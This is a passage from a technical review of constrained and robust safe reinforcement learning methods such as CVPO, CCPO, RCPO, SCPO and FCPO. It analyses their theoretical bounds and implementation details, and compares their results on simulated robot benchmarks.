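where the reward and cost are those of q. This confirms that the two steps work together as intended, but it does not guarantee that the trained policy earns more reward.

### Worst-case cost and recovery

CVPO drops CPO's requirement that the new policy's surrogate cost be within the limit. Proposition 2 bounds the consequences, provided that the old policy meets the limit:

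μ(πₖ₊₁) ≤ ℓ + ε/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε means the same as in CPO's bound. The new term, ε/(1 − γ), covers the rise in surrogate cost that the M-step could cause. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it raises the possible overshoot from about 1,400ε to 1,500ε.

The proof relies only on the old policy meeting the limit and the new one staying close to it. It doesn't use q, so the same bound would apply to an update that ignored cost. The proof also assumes that the KL is averaged over the states the current policy visits, whereas CVPO averages it over stored states from older policies.

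Proposition 3 states that after a bad M-step, the next E-step can find a distribution that meets the limit if πₖ meets it and δ is smaller than δᴱ, because πₖ is still inside the E-step's trust region. For Gaussian policies with small trust regions, Proposition 4 extends this to two bad M-steps in a row if δ is less than an eighth of δᴱ. Smaller steps make recovery easier but learning slower.

However, the argument again relies on treating one action as a whole episode. Suppose πₖ has an expected cost of 10, exactly at the limit, and a bad update produces a policy whose expected cost is 20. The next E-step evaluates one action from q followed by the bad policy. Even if q equals πₖ, the predicted cost may be close to 20, so the E-step may have no solution. The proposition would hold if the E-step evaluated q over whole episodes.

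### How the code applies the limit

A designer usually sets a limit on the undiscounted cost of an episode, but CVPO's critic predicts discounted cost from states throughout the episode. Liu and colleagues convert the limit by multiplying it by

(1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps. For a limit of 10, 300 steps and γ = 0.99, the converted limit is 3.17. This assumes that costs are equally likely at every step. If a total cost of 10 instead falls entirely within the first ten steps, the average prediction over all 300 steps is only 0.18, because most stored states come after the danger has passed. The E-step would then allow about 18 times the intended cost.

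FSRL uses the same conversion but departs from the theory in other ways. By default, it takes one gradient step on g per update instead of minimizing g fully. At its learning rate of 0.02, λ would need about 60 updates to rise from 0 to 1.23. λ therefore changes gradually, as in a Lagrangian method, and q is not guaranteed to be optimal or to meet the limit. FSRL also enforces the M-step's trust region with a capped penalty, which a large enough gain in the rest of the objective can outweigh.

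For continuous actions, CVPO calculates q only for a sample of actions from the current policy. FSRL samples 16 actions per state. If the policy brakes 5% of the time, 44% of these 16-action samples contain no braking, and the E-step cannot increase the weight of an action that is missing from the sample.

FSRL's code also appears to subtract the cost twice. While calculating g, it overwrites the stored reward predictions with Qᴿ − λQᶜ, then subtracts λQᶜ again to compute q. In the three-action example, this would double the effective weight to 2.46 and lower the expected cost of q from 1 to about 0.22. A policy trained with this code could be more cautious than one trained with CVPO's formula.

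### Separating data reuse from the new update

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated tasks with ten seeds per method. In one task, a car had to drive in a circle without leaving a safe zone. In the other four, a point robot or a car had to reach goals among obstacles that were either all fixed or a mix of fixed and moving. Episodes were shorter than in the original tasks, and the tasks with only fixed obstacles kept the same layout in every episode. CVPO collected 20 episodes per round and drew 300 stored steps for each update.

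CVPO reached the same reward as methods that discard old data, including CPO and Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, while incurring between a hundredth and a thousandth of their total cost. Much of this reduction probably comes from the replay buffer, which lets the agent learn from each step many times. The agent therefore needs fewer new steps and has fewer chances to incur costs while training.

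Comparing CVPO with other methods that reuse old data is a fairer test of the update itself. Liu and colleagues did this with Lagrangian versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), DDPG and TD3. All four methods used critics of the same size, trained in the same way. CVPO met the cost limit more reliably while keeping reward high. After training had settled, the Lagrangian methods that reused old data met the limit less well than those that did not, so data reuse alone does not explain CVPO's better control of cost.

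Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of how CVPO handles the cost limit, because the methods also differ in how they improve reward. A Lagrangian version of MPO would have been a better control, since it could use the same replay buffer and two-step update as CVPO.

In most tasks, at least three-quarters of CVPO's cost results were below the limit once training had settled. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that CVPO satisfies the constraint "state-wise, rather than in expectation". But the E-step averages predicted cost over a batch of states, so a low cost in one state can offset a high cost in another. The result therefore shows a margin below the limit but doesn't guarantee that every step meets the constraint.

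CVPO's main practical drawback is that it takes a lot of computing time, because it evaluates many actions per state and solves an optimization problem at every update. It was the slowest method in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

### One policy for many cost limits

A delivery robot may need a stricter limit in a crowded building than in an empty one. With CVPO, a designer would have to train a separate policy for each limit. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by giving the limit to the policy as an input. Its method, CCPO, collects data under a few limits and learns to act under others.

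The critics have to predict reward and cost for limits that the agent has never tried. CCPO splits each prediction into two lists of numbers, one that depends on the state and action and one that depends on the limit:

Q(s, a | ℓ) = ψ(s, a) · z(ℓ)

The network learns z from the limits used in training and estimates it for other limits. CCPO can then run the E-step for any limit without collecting new data, because the limit ℓ is just a number in the dual problem. The M-step trains one policy to imitate the resulting distributions for many limits at once.

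Yao and colleagues bound how far the cost can exceed a limit not used in training. The bound shrinks as the number of training limits grows, but it assumes that the split is exact, that z is close to a polynomial in ℓ and that the remaining errors are Gaussian. It holds only at a chosen confidence level and has no separate term for errors in the M-step.

In the experiments, data came from policies with limits of 20, 40 and 60, and the tests used 13 limits from 10 to 70. The table covers the ten new limits. "Excess" is the average cost above the limit, with episodes below it counted as zero. The Lagrangian SAC baseline also receives the limit as an input, while the Lagrangian TRPO baseline blends the actions of policies trained for the two nearest limits. Each result comes from five seeds, with 50 episodes per seed.

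| Task | CCPO excess | SAC excess | TRPO excess | CCPO reward | SAC reward | TRPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 699 | 767 | 699 |
| Car, circle | 1.5 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 402 | 331 | 461 |
| Drone, circle | 0.5 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 626 | 699 | 292 |
| Drone, run | 0.3 | 10.0 | 60.4 | 456 | 355 | 464 |
| Ant, run | 3.3 | 7.8 | 0.03 | 660 | 626 | 605 |

CCPO adapted to new limits much better than these baselines in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, the ant task, blending TRPO policies was safer but earned about 8% less reward. Even with six TRPO policies instead of three, blending had an average excess of 12.5 over the other four tasks and all 13 limits, compared with 0.7 for CCPO.

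The split critics seem to matter more for safety than the conditioned expectation-maximization step. With the drone on the circle task, removing the split critics raised the average excess over all limits from 0.3 to 8.7, while removing the conditioned step raised it to 2.4. Removing the critics had the larger effect in every task except the one with the ball.

### Later versions

CVPO's E-step depends on the absolute level of predicted cost, so if the critic underestimates every cost by 5, the limit is 5 too loose. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) also treats policy optimization as inference, but it uses advantages, where a constant error cancels. It limits the average cost advantage to (1 − γ)(ℓ − μ(πₖ)), so the remaining margin depends on an estimate of μ(πₖ), the current policy's total cost.

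Early in training, there may be no distribution within the KL limit that meets the cost limit. Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) address this in *SafeMPO* by requiring each update to move closer to the set of safe policies instead of reaching it at once. They prove that such a process converges to the safe set, and report that even its simplest version performed as well as or better than highly tuned alternatives.

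Yan's version, H-CVPO, handles actions that combine a choice with a quantity. For example, controlling a hybrid car means choosing between the electric motor and the engine and deciding how much power to use. The E-step reweights both parts together, and the M-step has a separate trust region for each. H-CVPO skips the M-step if q exceeds the limits by more than a set tolerance, so the network isn't trained to match a target that is unsafe by the critics' estimates.

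Yan tested H-CVPO on four simulated tasks with three cost limits each, using 320,000 steps and three seeds. H-CVPO had the highest average reward in all 12 settings and an average cost within the limit in ten. A Lagrangian method, HPPO-Lag, met the limit in nine but earned less reward. Individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average does not. In one setting with a limit of 1, H-CVPO's average cost was 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.97 between seeds, which is possible only if at least one of the three policies exceeded the limit.

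Removing cost from the E-step while keeping the rest of the algorithm turned eight of the 12 settings from safe to unsafe. In a parking task with a limit of 1, average cost rose from 1.06 to 51.4 and reward fell from 23.3 to −18.3. Both versions had the same amount of training, so the E-step's cost term clearly contributes to safety, but this test does not show that it works better than a Lagrangian weight. The effects of the separate trust regions and the check on q varied more with the task and the limit.

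## Keeping cost limits when the environment differs from training

A policy that meets its cost limit in a simulator may exceed it in the real world if floors are more slippery or brakes are weaker. Sun and colleagues designed Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) to keep expected cost within the limit in every environment in a chosen set. "Worst case" here means the environment in that set with the highest expected cost, not the worst episodes, as in WCSAC, or the worst step of an episode, as in SCPO.

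### Uncertainty sets and robust values

RCPO builds this uncertainty set, 𝒫, around the simulator's transition probabilities, p₀, which give the chance of each next state after each action. A common choice is every environment p with

KL(p(· | s, a), p₀(· | s, a)) ≤ κ for every state s and action a.

The radius κ limits how far the real environment may differ from the simulator, whereas δ limits how far one update may change the policy. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a radius like κ a robustness budget.

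A policy's robust value function gives its expected further cost from each state in the worst environment. For costs, it satisfies

V(s) = E[c(s, a) + γ · max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E[V(s′)]]

where the action a comes from the policy and the next state s′ from p. The maximum can be taken separately for each state and action because the probabilities for one pair do not restrict those for any other. This property is called rectangularity. Without such an assumption, computing the worst case is NP-hard, as Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*.

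A two-state problem, adapted from one in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), shows how a small change can break a limit. A robot is either driving normally, at no cost, or skidding, at a cost of 1. It always recovers from a skid by the next step. Slow driving never causes a skid, while fast driving causes one with probability 5% in the simulator. If x is the overall chance of a skid at each normal step, the expected cost is

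γx / ((1 − γ)(1 + γx))

With γ = 0.99, a robot that always drives fast has an expected cost of 4.7 and meets a limit of 5. If the real chance of a skid is 8.4%, its expected cost is 7.6, which exceeds the limit. A radius of only 0.01 is enough to include that environment. The last two columns of the table describe the policy that drives fast as often as it can while still meeting the limit in the worst environment.

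| Radius κ | Highest skid chance in the set | Worst-case cost if always fast | Fast driving allowed | Cost in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.7 | 100% | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 7.6 | 64% | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 17.3% | 14.6 | 31% | 1.5 |

A larger set gives more protection but lowers reward. At κ = 0.1, the robot gives up more than two-thirds of its fast driving, and if the simulator was accurate, it uses less than a third of its cost budget.

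### An update with two worst environments

The environment that lowers reward most need not be the one that raises cost most. A weak battery might cause most of a delivery robot's delays, while wet floors cause most of its crashes. RCPO therefore searches for two environments at each update: pᴿ, where the current policy πₖ earns the least, and pᶜ, where it costs the most. It runs πₖ in both and then takes two steps:

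1. Find the policy π′ that maximizes E[Aᴿ(s, a)] in pᴿ, subject to D(π′, πₖ) ≤ δ.
2. Find the policy πₖ₊₁ closest to π′ in KL divergence, subject to U(πₖ) + E[Aᶜ(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ ℓ.

U(πₖ) is the policy's worst-case expected cost, and the cost advantages come from pᶜ. PCPO uses the same two steps with a single environment. Sun and colleagues prefer the two steps to CPO's one-step update because the latter may have no solution when πₖ exceeds the cost limit. In that case, RCPO's second step can leave the trust region, whereas CPO's recovery step stays inside it.

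As printed, the second step omits the division by 1 − γ, although an earlier formula in the same paper includes it. With γ = 0.995, the value in the largest experiment, this would make every predicted change in cost 200 times too small.

Each policy has its own worst environment. Sun and colleagues prove that worst-case cost rises by no more than the cost increase in the new policy's worst environment, because the old policy's worst-case cost is at least as high as its cost in that environment. But nobody knows that environment before choosing the new policy, so RCPO uses the old policy's worst environment instead. Sun and colleagues show that this substitution is accurate for reward when the policy changes very little.

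RCPO can fail when the two worst environments have almost the same cost. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and the set contains only two environments. The current policy costs 4.9 with wet floors and 4.8 with weak brakes. An update that lowers the wet-floor cost by 0.3 may raise the weak-brake cost by 0.3, to 5.1. RCPO would then predict an improvement even though the worst-case cost had gone over the limit. This is less likely with a KL set because its worst environment usually shifts gradually as the policy changes.

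### Bounds that depend only on closeness

If πₖ meets the limit throughout the set, Theorem 4.3 bounds the next policy's worst-case cost:

U(πₖ₊₁) ≤ ℓ + e + M · (3L + 2γε/(1 − γ)) · √(δ/2) / (1 − γ)

Here e is the error in the search for the worst environment, and M is the largest ratio between πₖ's rates of visiting the same state in any two environments from the set. L is the square root of the number of actions, divided by (1 − γ)², and ε is CPO's ε measured in the new policy's worst environment.

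The bound is far too loose to guarantee a robot's safety. With two actions, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and M at its minimum of 1, the L term alone is about 300,000, while the maximum possible cost is 100 if no step costs more than 1. The trust region would have to be about nine million times smaller for the bound to exclude any possible cost. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, L is infinite.

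The reward bound has the same form, with 2L in place of 3L and no e. It is negative, so it only limits how much worst-case reward one update can lose, although Sun and colleagues present it as a guarantee of improvement. The proofs rely on the new policy being close to the old one and, for cost, on the old one meeting the limit, so they would also apply to a small update that ignored both reward and cost. CPO's reward bound is better in this respect, because it relies on the new policy having a surrogate reward at least as high as the old one's.

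When πₖ exceeds the limit by b, Theorem 4.4 replaces δ in the cost bound with a larger quantity that grows with b, because the second step can leave the trust region.

### Searching for the worst environment

In a small problem, RCPO can adjust every transition probability directly. It repeatedly changes the probabilities in the direction that raises cost, then moves them back into the set if they leave it. Large state spaces have too many probabilities for this, so Sun and colleagues use fewer parameters to describe an environment.

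RCPO's formula for large discrete problems is based on the known form of the worst environment in a KL set. That environment multiplies the simulator's probability of each next state s′ by exp(V(s′)/λ), where λ is a temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes costly next states more likely. In the skidding example with κ = 0.01, this multiplies the odds of a skid by 1.73. RCPO replaces V(s′) with a weighted sum of features of the next state, and the search adjusts the weights and temperatures. For continuous states, it can use a mixture of bell curves and adjust their centres and widths.

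Every environment in the set gives a cost no higher than the true worst case, so an incomplete search can only err by making the policy look safer than it is. Sun and colleagues argue that a large enough neural network can keep this error small, but training may still miss the worst environment even if the network can represent it. RCPO also needs a simulator with adjustable transition probabilities, because it has to collect episodes in the environments it finds.

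### Tests with changed odds and added noise

Sun and colleagues tested RCPO on three small problems with KL sets, using five runs per method. They set a minimum "utility" instead of a maximum cost, which is the same kind of limit with the sign reversed. The third column gives the least favourable odds that each radius allows.

| Problem | κ | Change allowed by the set | Minimum utility | Methods that met the limit |
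|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on coin tosses | 0.1 | Chance of heads falls from 60% to 38% | 2.5 | RCPO only |
| Moving along 40 nodes | 0.15 | Chance of slipping rises from 10% to 30% | 6 | All |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 0.1 | Base chance of slipping not given | 0.7 | RCPO only |

These changes are large. In the betting problem, where the gambler wins on heads, they turn a favourable bet into a losing one. PCPO and another projection method, CUP, trained only for the simulator's odds. R3C estimated worst-case values but improved the policy with an ordinary update, and robust value iteration (RVI) maximized worst-case reward without a cost limit. RCPO earned almost as much as RVI in the betting problem and more than PCPO and CUP on the frozen lake. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no table of final values.

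A harder test used Point Gather, in which a simulated robot collects green apples and must limit how many red fruit it picks up. Sun and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the environment but did not report its size. RCPO met the limit of 0.1 and earned much more reward than CPO, PCPO and CUP. CUP broke the limit so badly that Sun and colleagues left its constraint results out of the plot.

None of the competing methods in Point Gather was designed for a changed environment. A control that trained CPO in a simulator with varying noise would have shown whether searching for the worst environment works better than training in many different ones.

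### Methods that penalize large policy changes

Three methods from 2025 replace the fixed radius δ with a KL penalty or an equivalent update, so each policy still stays fairly close to the previous one.

Ma and colleagues also prove that strong duality can fail with an uncertainty set, which is a reason to avoid Lagrangian methods here. Strong duality means that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value, and it holds in an ordinary CMDP under mild conditions. In their two-state counterexample, the agent earns reward in one state but must spend enough time in the other to reach a minimum utility. Suppose its "move" action succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%, γ is 0.5 and the minimum utility is 0.1. The best policy then moves 42% of the time, but for any weight on utility, the Lagrangian is highest when the agent either never moves or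 always moves. Never moving falls short of the minimum utility, and always moving earns 16% less than the best policy.

Their method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), avoids the weight. It improves worst-case utility when the policy breaks a limit and worst-case reward otherwise, and it keeps the best policy so far that meets the limits within a tolerance. RRPO's theorem includes an error proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, so a larger set weakens the guarantee as well as lowering reward. In a test with a car on a hill, Ma and colleagues raised gravity by 20%, from 0.0025 to 0.003. RRPO broke the speed limit much less often than CRPO, a similar method trained only for normal gravity.

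Robust Natural Policy Gradient (RNPG), by Ganguly and colleagues, also treats reward and cost separately. It divides the main objective, written as a cost, by a large constant and compares the result with the worst violation of any limit. Each update lowers whichever is larger. If the best policy stays below every limit by a known margin, RNPG provably finds a policy that meets all the limits and comes within ε of the best objective. This takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε².

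However, the proof assumes that no environment in the set makes any outcome more than 1/γ times as likely as it is in the simulator. With γ = 0.99, a 5% chance of skidding could rise to only about 5.05%, so the guarantee would not cover even κ = 0.01. Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments. In a six-state swimming problem, RNPG met the cost limit and took 49 seconds. EPIRC-PGS, which uses a binary search, took 191 to 290 seconds and exceeded the limit.

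*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps a Lagrangian weight on cost and trains a single adverse environment to make the weighted combination of reward and cost as bad as possible. This needs one search instead of RCPO's two, but when the weight on cost is low, the search mainly finds environments that reduce reward. The method then adjusts the weight based on cost in those environments, even if the policy would break the limit in another environment in the set.

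Bossens and Nitanda test their method by moving each uncertain parameter up or down by the same fraction of its allowed range, and they try every combination of directions. With three parameters, this gives eight environments at each level of change. The method scored higher than versions of PPO and an earlier robust method on reward minus a penalty for violations. Bossens and Nitanda caution that even these tests may miss the worst environment.

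### Choosing a set that contains the real environment

None of these guarantees applies if the real environment is outside the set. In the skidding example, the policy trained with κ = 0.01 can handle a skid chance of up to 8.4%. If the real chance is 12%, its expected cost is 7.0, which is over the limit of 5. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) objects that robust methods require a designer to choose the set in advance, which assumes some knowledge of how the environment will change.

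Real measurements can help in choosing κ. If a robot skids 10 times in 200 fast steps, the upper 95% confidence bound on its chance of skidding is just over 8%, so κ = 0.01 would be a reasonable choice. A robot with thousands of states and actions would need far more data, because conditions may differ for each state-action pair.

No finite radius κ covers an accident that never happens in the simulator, because the KL divergence is infinite if the real environment allows an outcome to which the simulator gives zero probability. Ma and colleagues used another distance, which allows for environments where new outcomes have some probability, and trained RRPO on a grid where every move succeeded. RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe when they made the grid slippery, while CRPO learned the shortest path.

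Rectangular sets can also be too cautious, because they allow the worst conditions everywhere at once. Suppose a robot crosses 100 floor tiles, with a skid chance of 0.1% on a dry tile and 1% on a wet one. If at most ten tiles are ever wet, the highest expected number of skids is 0.19. A rectangular set that allows any tile to be wet gives 1.0, about five times as many, so the robot would slow down to guard against more wet tiles than there can be.

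*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) takes a less rigid approach. Its agent trains in many randomized simulators, then uses a small amount of real experience to infer what kind of environment it is in and adjust how cautious it is. Faulty sensors can make a robot misjudge its position even when the environment behaves as expected. *TCRL* (2026) addresses this by training against disturbances to the observed state that are linked from one step to the next.

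## Comparisons with Lagrangian and other simpler methods

A Lagrangian method adds only an adjustable weight on cost to an ordinary learning algorithm. SCPO, ASCPO and the CVaR methods add special critics, extended states or constrained updates, so they have to perform better to justify the added complexity. The published evidence that they do is less clear than the tables suggest, partly because some of the most favourable comparisons set the cost limit to zero.

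### What a limit of zero tests

When the cost limit is zero, CPO, SCPO and ASCPO all allow the same policies, as the ASCPO experiments illustrated. The CVaR methods also allow the same policies, because a CVaR of zero forces the mean cost to be zero.

Even Canary's limit, which Tangri and Calliess describe as stricter than a CVaR limit, is identical to it when the allowed cost is zero. Only the probability limit differs, because it still allows some cost in a fraction α of episodes. Delivery robot B, which crashes on 1% of its trips, would satisfy P(C > 0) ≤ 1% but violate all the other limits.

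The main comparisons of SCPO and ASCPO with other methods therefore show which method gets closest to zero cost in a given amount of training, not which kind of limit is safer. This is useful to a designer who wants no collisions at all, but the ranking depends on the cost signal, the update and the settings as well as on the idea behind the limit.

A limit of zero also handicaps some of the simpler methods. The average cost cannot fall below zero, so a Lagrangian weight can never come down again. TRPO-IPO, another method in the SCPO experiments, has a worse problem. As Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe it in *GUARD*, a benchmark of safe learning methods, TRPO-IPO adds the following term to the reward objective:

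log(ℓ − μ(π)) / t

Here t is a positive constant. The term falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the limit, which keeps the policy below the limit. With ℓ = 0, the term is undefined for any policy with positive expected cost, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. In the tables for SCPO, the reward, episode cost and cost rate of TRPO-IPO are identical to those of unconstrained TRPO in eight of the 14 suites, so the cost term probably had no effect there.

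### Why SCPO came closer to zero

The following averages cover all 14 suites in the SCPO experiments. They are only a rough summary because hazard and pillar costs are in different units.

| Method | Average episode cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 0.61 | 2.56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.32 | 2.56 |
| CPO | 0.31 | 2.56 |
| TRPO-FAC | 0.23 | 2.56 |
| SCPO | 0.08 | 2.53 |

CPO's constrained update had no clear advantage over a Lagrangian weight. TRPO-FAC, in which a network sets a separate Lagrangian weight for each state, had a lower episode cost than CPO in nine suites. SCPO had a lower episode cost than all three in every suite, with slightly lower reward. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a network to set the weights, as TRPO-FAC does.

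SCPO limits a maximum cost instead of a total, and it does not discount cost increments, while these other methods discount costs with γ = 0.99. Zhao and colleagues attribute the other methods' failure to their use of discounted total cost, but that explanation combines the two differences. Running CPO with undiscounted costs would separate them.

Limiting the maximum single-step cost instead of the total may well help by itself. A robot stuck against a pillar for 50 steps adds 50 to the total but raises the maximum only to 1. One such episode can dominate CPO's cost estimate for a whole batch, whereas SCPO counts it the same as a brief touch. If the aim is to avoid all contact, SCPO's signal is less noisy.

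SCPO's policy also receives the highest cost so far as an input. Zhao and colleagues write that they gave the other methods every advantage that SCPO had, including equivalent trust-region updates, but they do not say whether this included the extra input. Its inclusion or omission probably made little difference, because for a method that limits total cost, the highest cost so far has no bearing on the costs still to come.

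Sub-sampling zero targets could matter more. Zhao and colleagues argue that it would not help the other methods, because an ordinary cost critic usually has far fewer zero targets than nonzero ones. Their results contradict this for well-trained policies. With one pillar, CPO's average episode cost was 0.23, and each step of contact costs 1, so at least 76% of episodes had no contact and therefore only zero cost targets. CPO with sub-sampling would have been a reasonable control.

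The Lagrangian method may also have put too little weight on cost. Its learning rate was 0.005, and most robots trained for 200 rounds. If the weight started at zero and rose once per round in proportion to the cost, an average cost of 0.5 would bring it to only 0.5 by the end. When Zhao and colleagues tested larger weights on the point robot among eight hazards, the episode cost and the cost rate both fell substantially, but the robot learned to earn reward much more slowly. SCPO learned faster and reached a lower episode cost, with a comparable cost rate. Still, the test shows that the main tables understate how safe a Lagrangian method can be.

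The ranking also depends on the measure. With the point robot and one hazard, CPO had a lower episode cost than TRPO-FAC at the end of training (0.17 compared with 0.33) but a higher cost rate (0.0045 compared with 0.0040). The episode cost describes the final policy, while the cost rate covers all of training.

With only two training runs per figure, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about nine standard deviations in each direction, compared with about 1.2 for five runs. SCPO leads in all 14 suites, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the size of its lead in any one suite is very uncertain.

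### Steadier Lagrangian weights

A common criticism of Lagrangian methods is that cost swings above and below the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's average cost is 35 for ten rounds, and each round adds 0.01 times the excess to the weight on the cost penalty. The weight rises from 0 to 1. If the cost then drops to 25, the weight stays at 1 and may push the cost well below the limit. The weight falls only while the cost is below the limit, and once it has fallen, the cost may overshoot again.

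Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a problem in control engineering. Achiam and Abbeel had earlier helped to develop CPO. The usual weight depends only on the accumulated excess, which engineers call integral control. Their method adds two terms:

weight = K₁ · (sum of past excesses) + K₂ · (current excess) + K₃ · (recent rise in cost)

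The weight cannot go below zero. With K₂ = 0.1, an excess of 10 adds 1 to the weight immediately, and this contribution disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The last term responds to a rising cost before the policy breaks the limit. Stooke and colleagues report that their algorithm gets better results in Safety Gym than any earlier method, is less sensitive to settings, and is almost as simple as the original.

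*Saute RL* (2022), a paper on a different approach to safety, reports no significant difference between the PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods, even after considerable tuning. It also reports that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on Reacher, a robot-arm task.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the combined effect of everything that disturbs the cost, including changes in the policy itself, and adjusts the weight to compensate. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its formula. The paper reports 74% fewer violations in the best case, and all of its tests were in simulation.

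### CPO against Lagrangian methods

The GUARD benchmark offers a fairly neutral comparison of CPO with Lagrangian methods. GUARD and SCPO share some authors, but GUARD tested only methods proposed by other groups. Every method was built on TRPO and used the same network size and training procedure. The Lagrangian methods were the safest, followed by CPO and its variants, even though CPO has a theoretical bound on how far one update can exceed the cost limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-FAC have no guarantee of meeting it. GUARD's eight algorithms do not include SCPO, CVPO or any CVaR method.

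Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a newer comparison, with a positive cost limit, in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested CPO and a PID Lagrangian method based on PPO alongside their method, FCPO, on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The limit on average episode cost was 25, and training ran for ten million steps. The table gives the results after training.

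| Task | CPO reward | CPO cost | PID reward | PID cost | FCPO reward | FCPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 87.0 | 15.0 | 86.6 | 46.9 | 96.2 | 13.7 |
| Car, circle | 37.3 | 64.7 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.7 | 16.1 |
| Point, goal | 20.0 | 26.5 | 9.4 | 28.6 | 21.3 | 29.8 |
| Car, goal | 22.5 | 30.3 | 12.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Ant | 3,031 | 14.3 | 3,271 | 30.0 | 3,336 | 17.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,844 | 21.0 | 3,002 | 2.2 | 3,053 | 5.1 |
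| Swimmer | 39.5 | 26.7 | 41.3 | 23.2 | 147.4 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 | 0.2 | 6,408 | 36.5 | 6,620 | 5.9 |

Neither CPO nor the PID method is clearly better. CPO met the limit in four tasks and the PID method in three. CPO earned more reward in the four navigation tasks, while the PID method earned more in the four running and swimming tasks. CPO's more complex update took 22% to 32% longer. CPO's figures for the car in the circle task are doubtful because they match those of P3O, another method in the comparison, to the last digit, probably through a copying error.

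These figures come from one training run per method, tested with ten random seeds. The tests therefore measure how well each trained policy performs on different layouts, not how reliably each method trains.

Sun and colleagues also switched off exploration noise during testing, so the agent always took its most probable action, which changed the results a great deal. In the circle task with the point robot, FCPO's reward was about 48 during training and 96 in the test. For the humanoid, FCPO's average cost was about 24 in training and 5.9 in the test. Each method had adjusted its policy to meet the limit with noise, so the limit never directly controlled the noise-free policy used in the test. The PID method's test cost of 36.5 for the humanoid therefore does not prove that it failed to hold the limit during training.

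GUARD and the FCPO experiments compare only methods that discard old data, so the data reuse that complicated the CVPO results does not affect their comparisons.

### Replacing the limit with a penalty on the excess

FCPO keeps CPO's limit on expected cost but removes the need for a recovery step by penalizing only the predicted excess:

maximize L(π) − σ · max(0, Lᶜ(π) − ℓ), subject to D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

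Here σ is the penalty for each unit of cost above the limit. Every policy in the trust region is now allowed, so the problem always has a solution.

Suppose that, near the limit, each extra unit of cost lets the robot earn 3 more reward. If the penalty σ for each unit of cost above the limit is 2, the robot gains by exceeding the limit. If σ is anything above 3, the robot loses by exceeding it, so the best policy stops exactly at the limit. This is an advantage over an ordinary penalty on all costs, where a weight of 5 would make the robot too cautious. Sun and colleagues prove that the penalized and constrained problems have the same solution if σ is at least as large as the best Lagrangian weight.

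FCPO's bound on the next policy's cost is CPO's bound plus the predicted excess, so FCPO offers no stronger protection than CPO for a single update. FCPO also has a proof that violations never increase from one update to the next, but the proof requires exact averages and a version of the algorithm with large allowances for error. The practical version omits these allowances, as CPO does.

In practice, FCPO is closer to a Lagrangian method than to CPO. It improves the policy, updates the permitted excess and adjusts a Lagrangian weight in turn. It trains the network with PPO's objective and stops a round of updates once the KL divergence exceeds δ. Sun and colleagues observe that the weight behaves as if a PID controller were adjusting it.

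In six of the eight tasks, FCPO had the highest reward while meeting the limit. Its lead was largest with the swimmer, where its reward was more than three times that of any other method. P3O, which uses the same kind of penalty without FCPO's trust region or alternating procedure, got almost no reward in the two goal tasks. This suggests that these additions contribute to FCPO's lead, but Sun and colleagues did not test them separately, so either could account for most of the improvement.

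FCPO exceeded the cost limit in the two goal tasks. Varying the penalty factor σ between 5 and 40 left the point robot's average training cost between 27 and 34, still above the limit, so inaccurate cost predictions are a more likely cause than a weak penalty.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Sauté RL is a simpler way to impose a hard limit on each episode's total cost. It adds the remaining budget to the state, so the policy can act more cautiously as the budget runs out. Once the budget is gone, a large penalty replaces the reward for the rest of the episode. An ordinary learning algorithm then maximizes this modified reward without a Lagrangian weight or constrained update. CVaR-CPO extends the state similarly but still needs a distributional critic, a trial threshold and a weight.

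*Saute RL* compares the methods on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. The table shows results from the training data. Higher values in the first column are presumably better, because the unconstrained method has the highest, although the paper calls this column a cost.

| Method | Task score | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
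| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR limit, α = 0.01 | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
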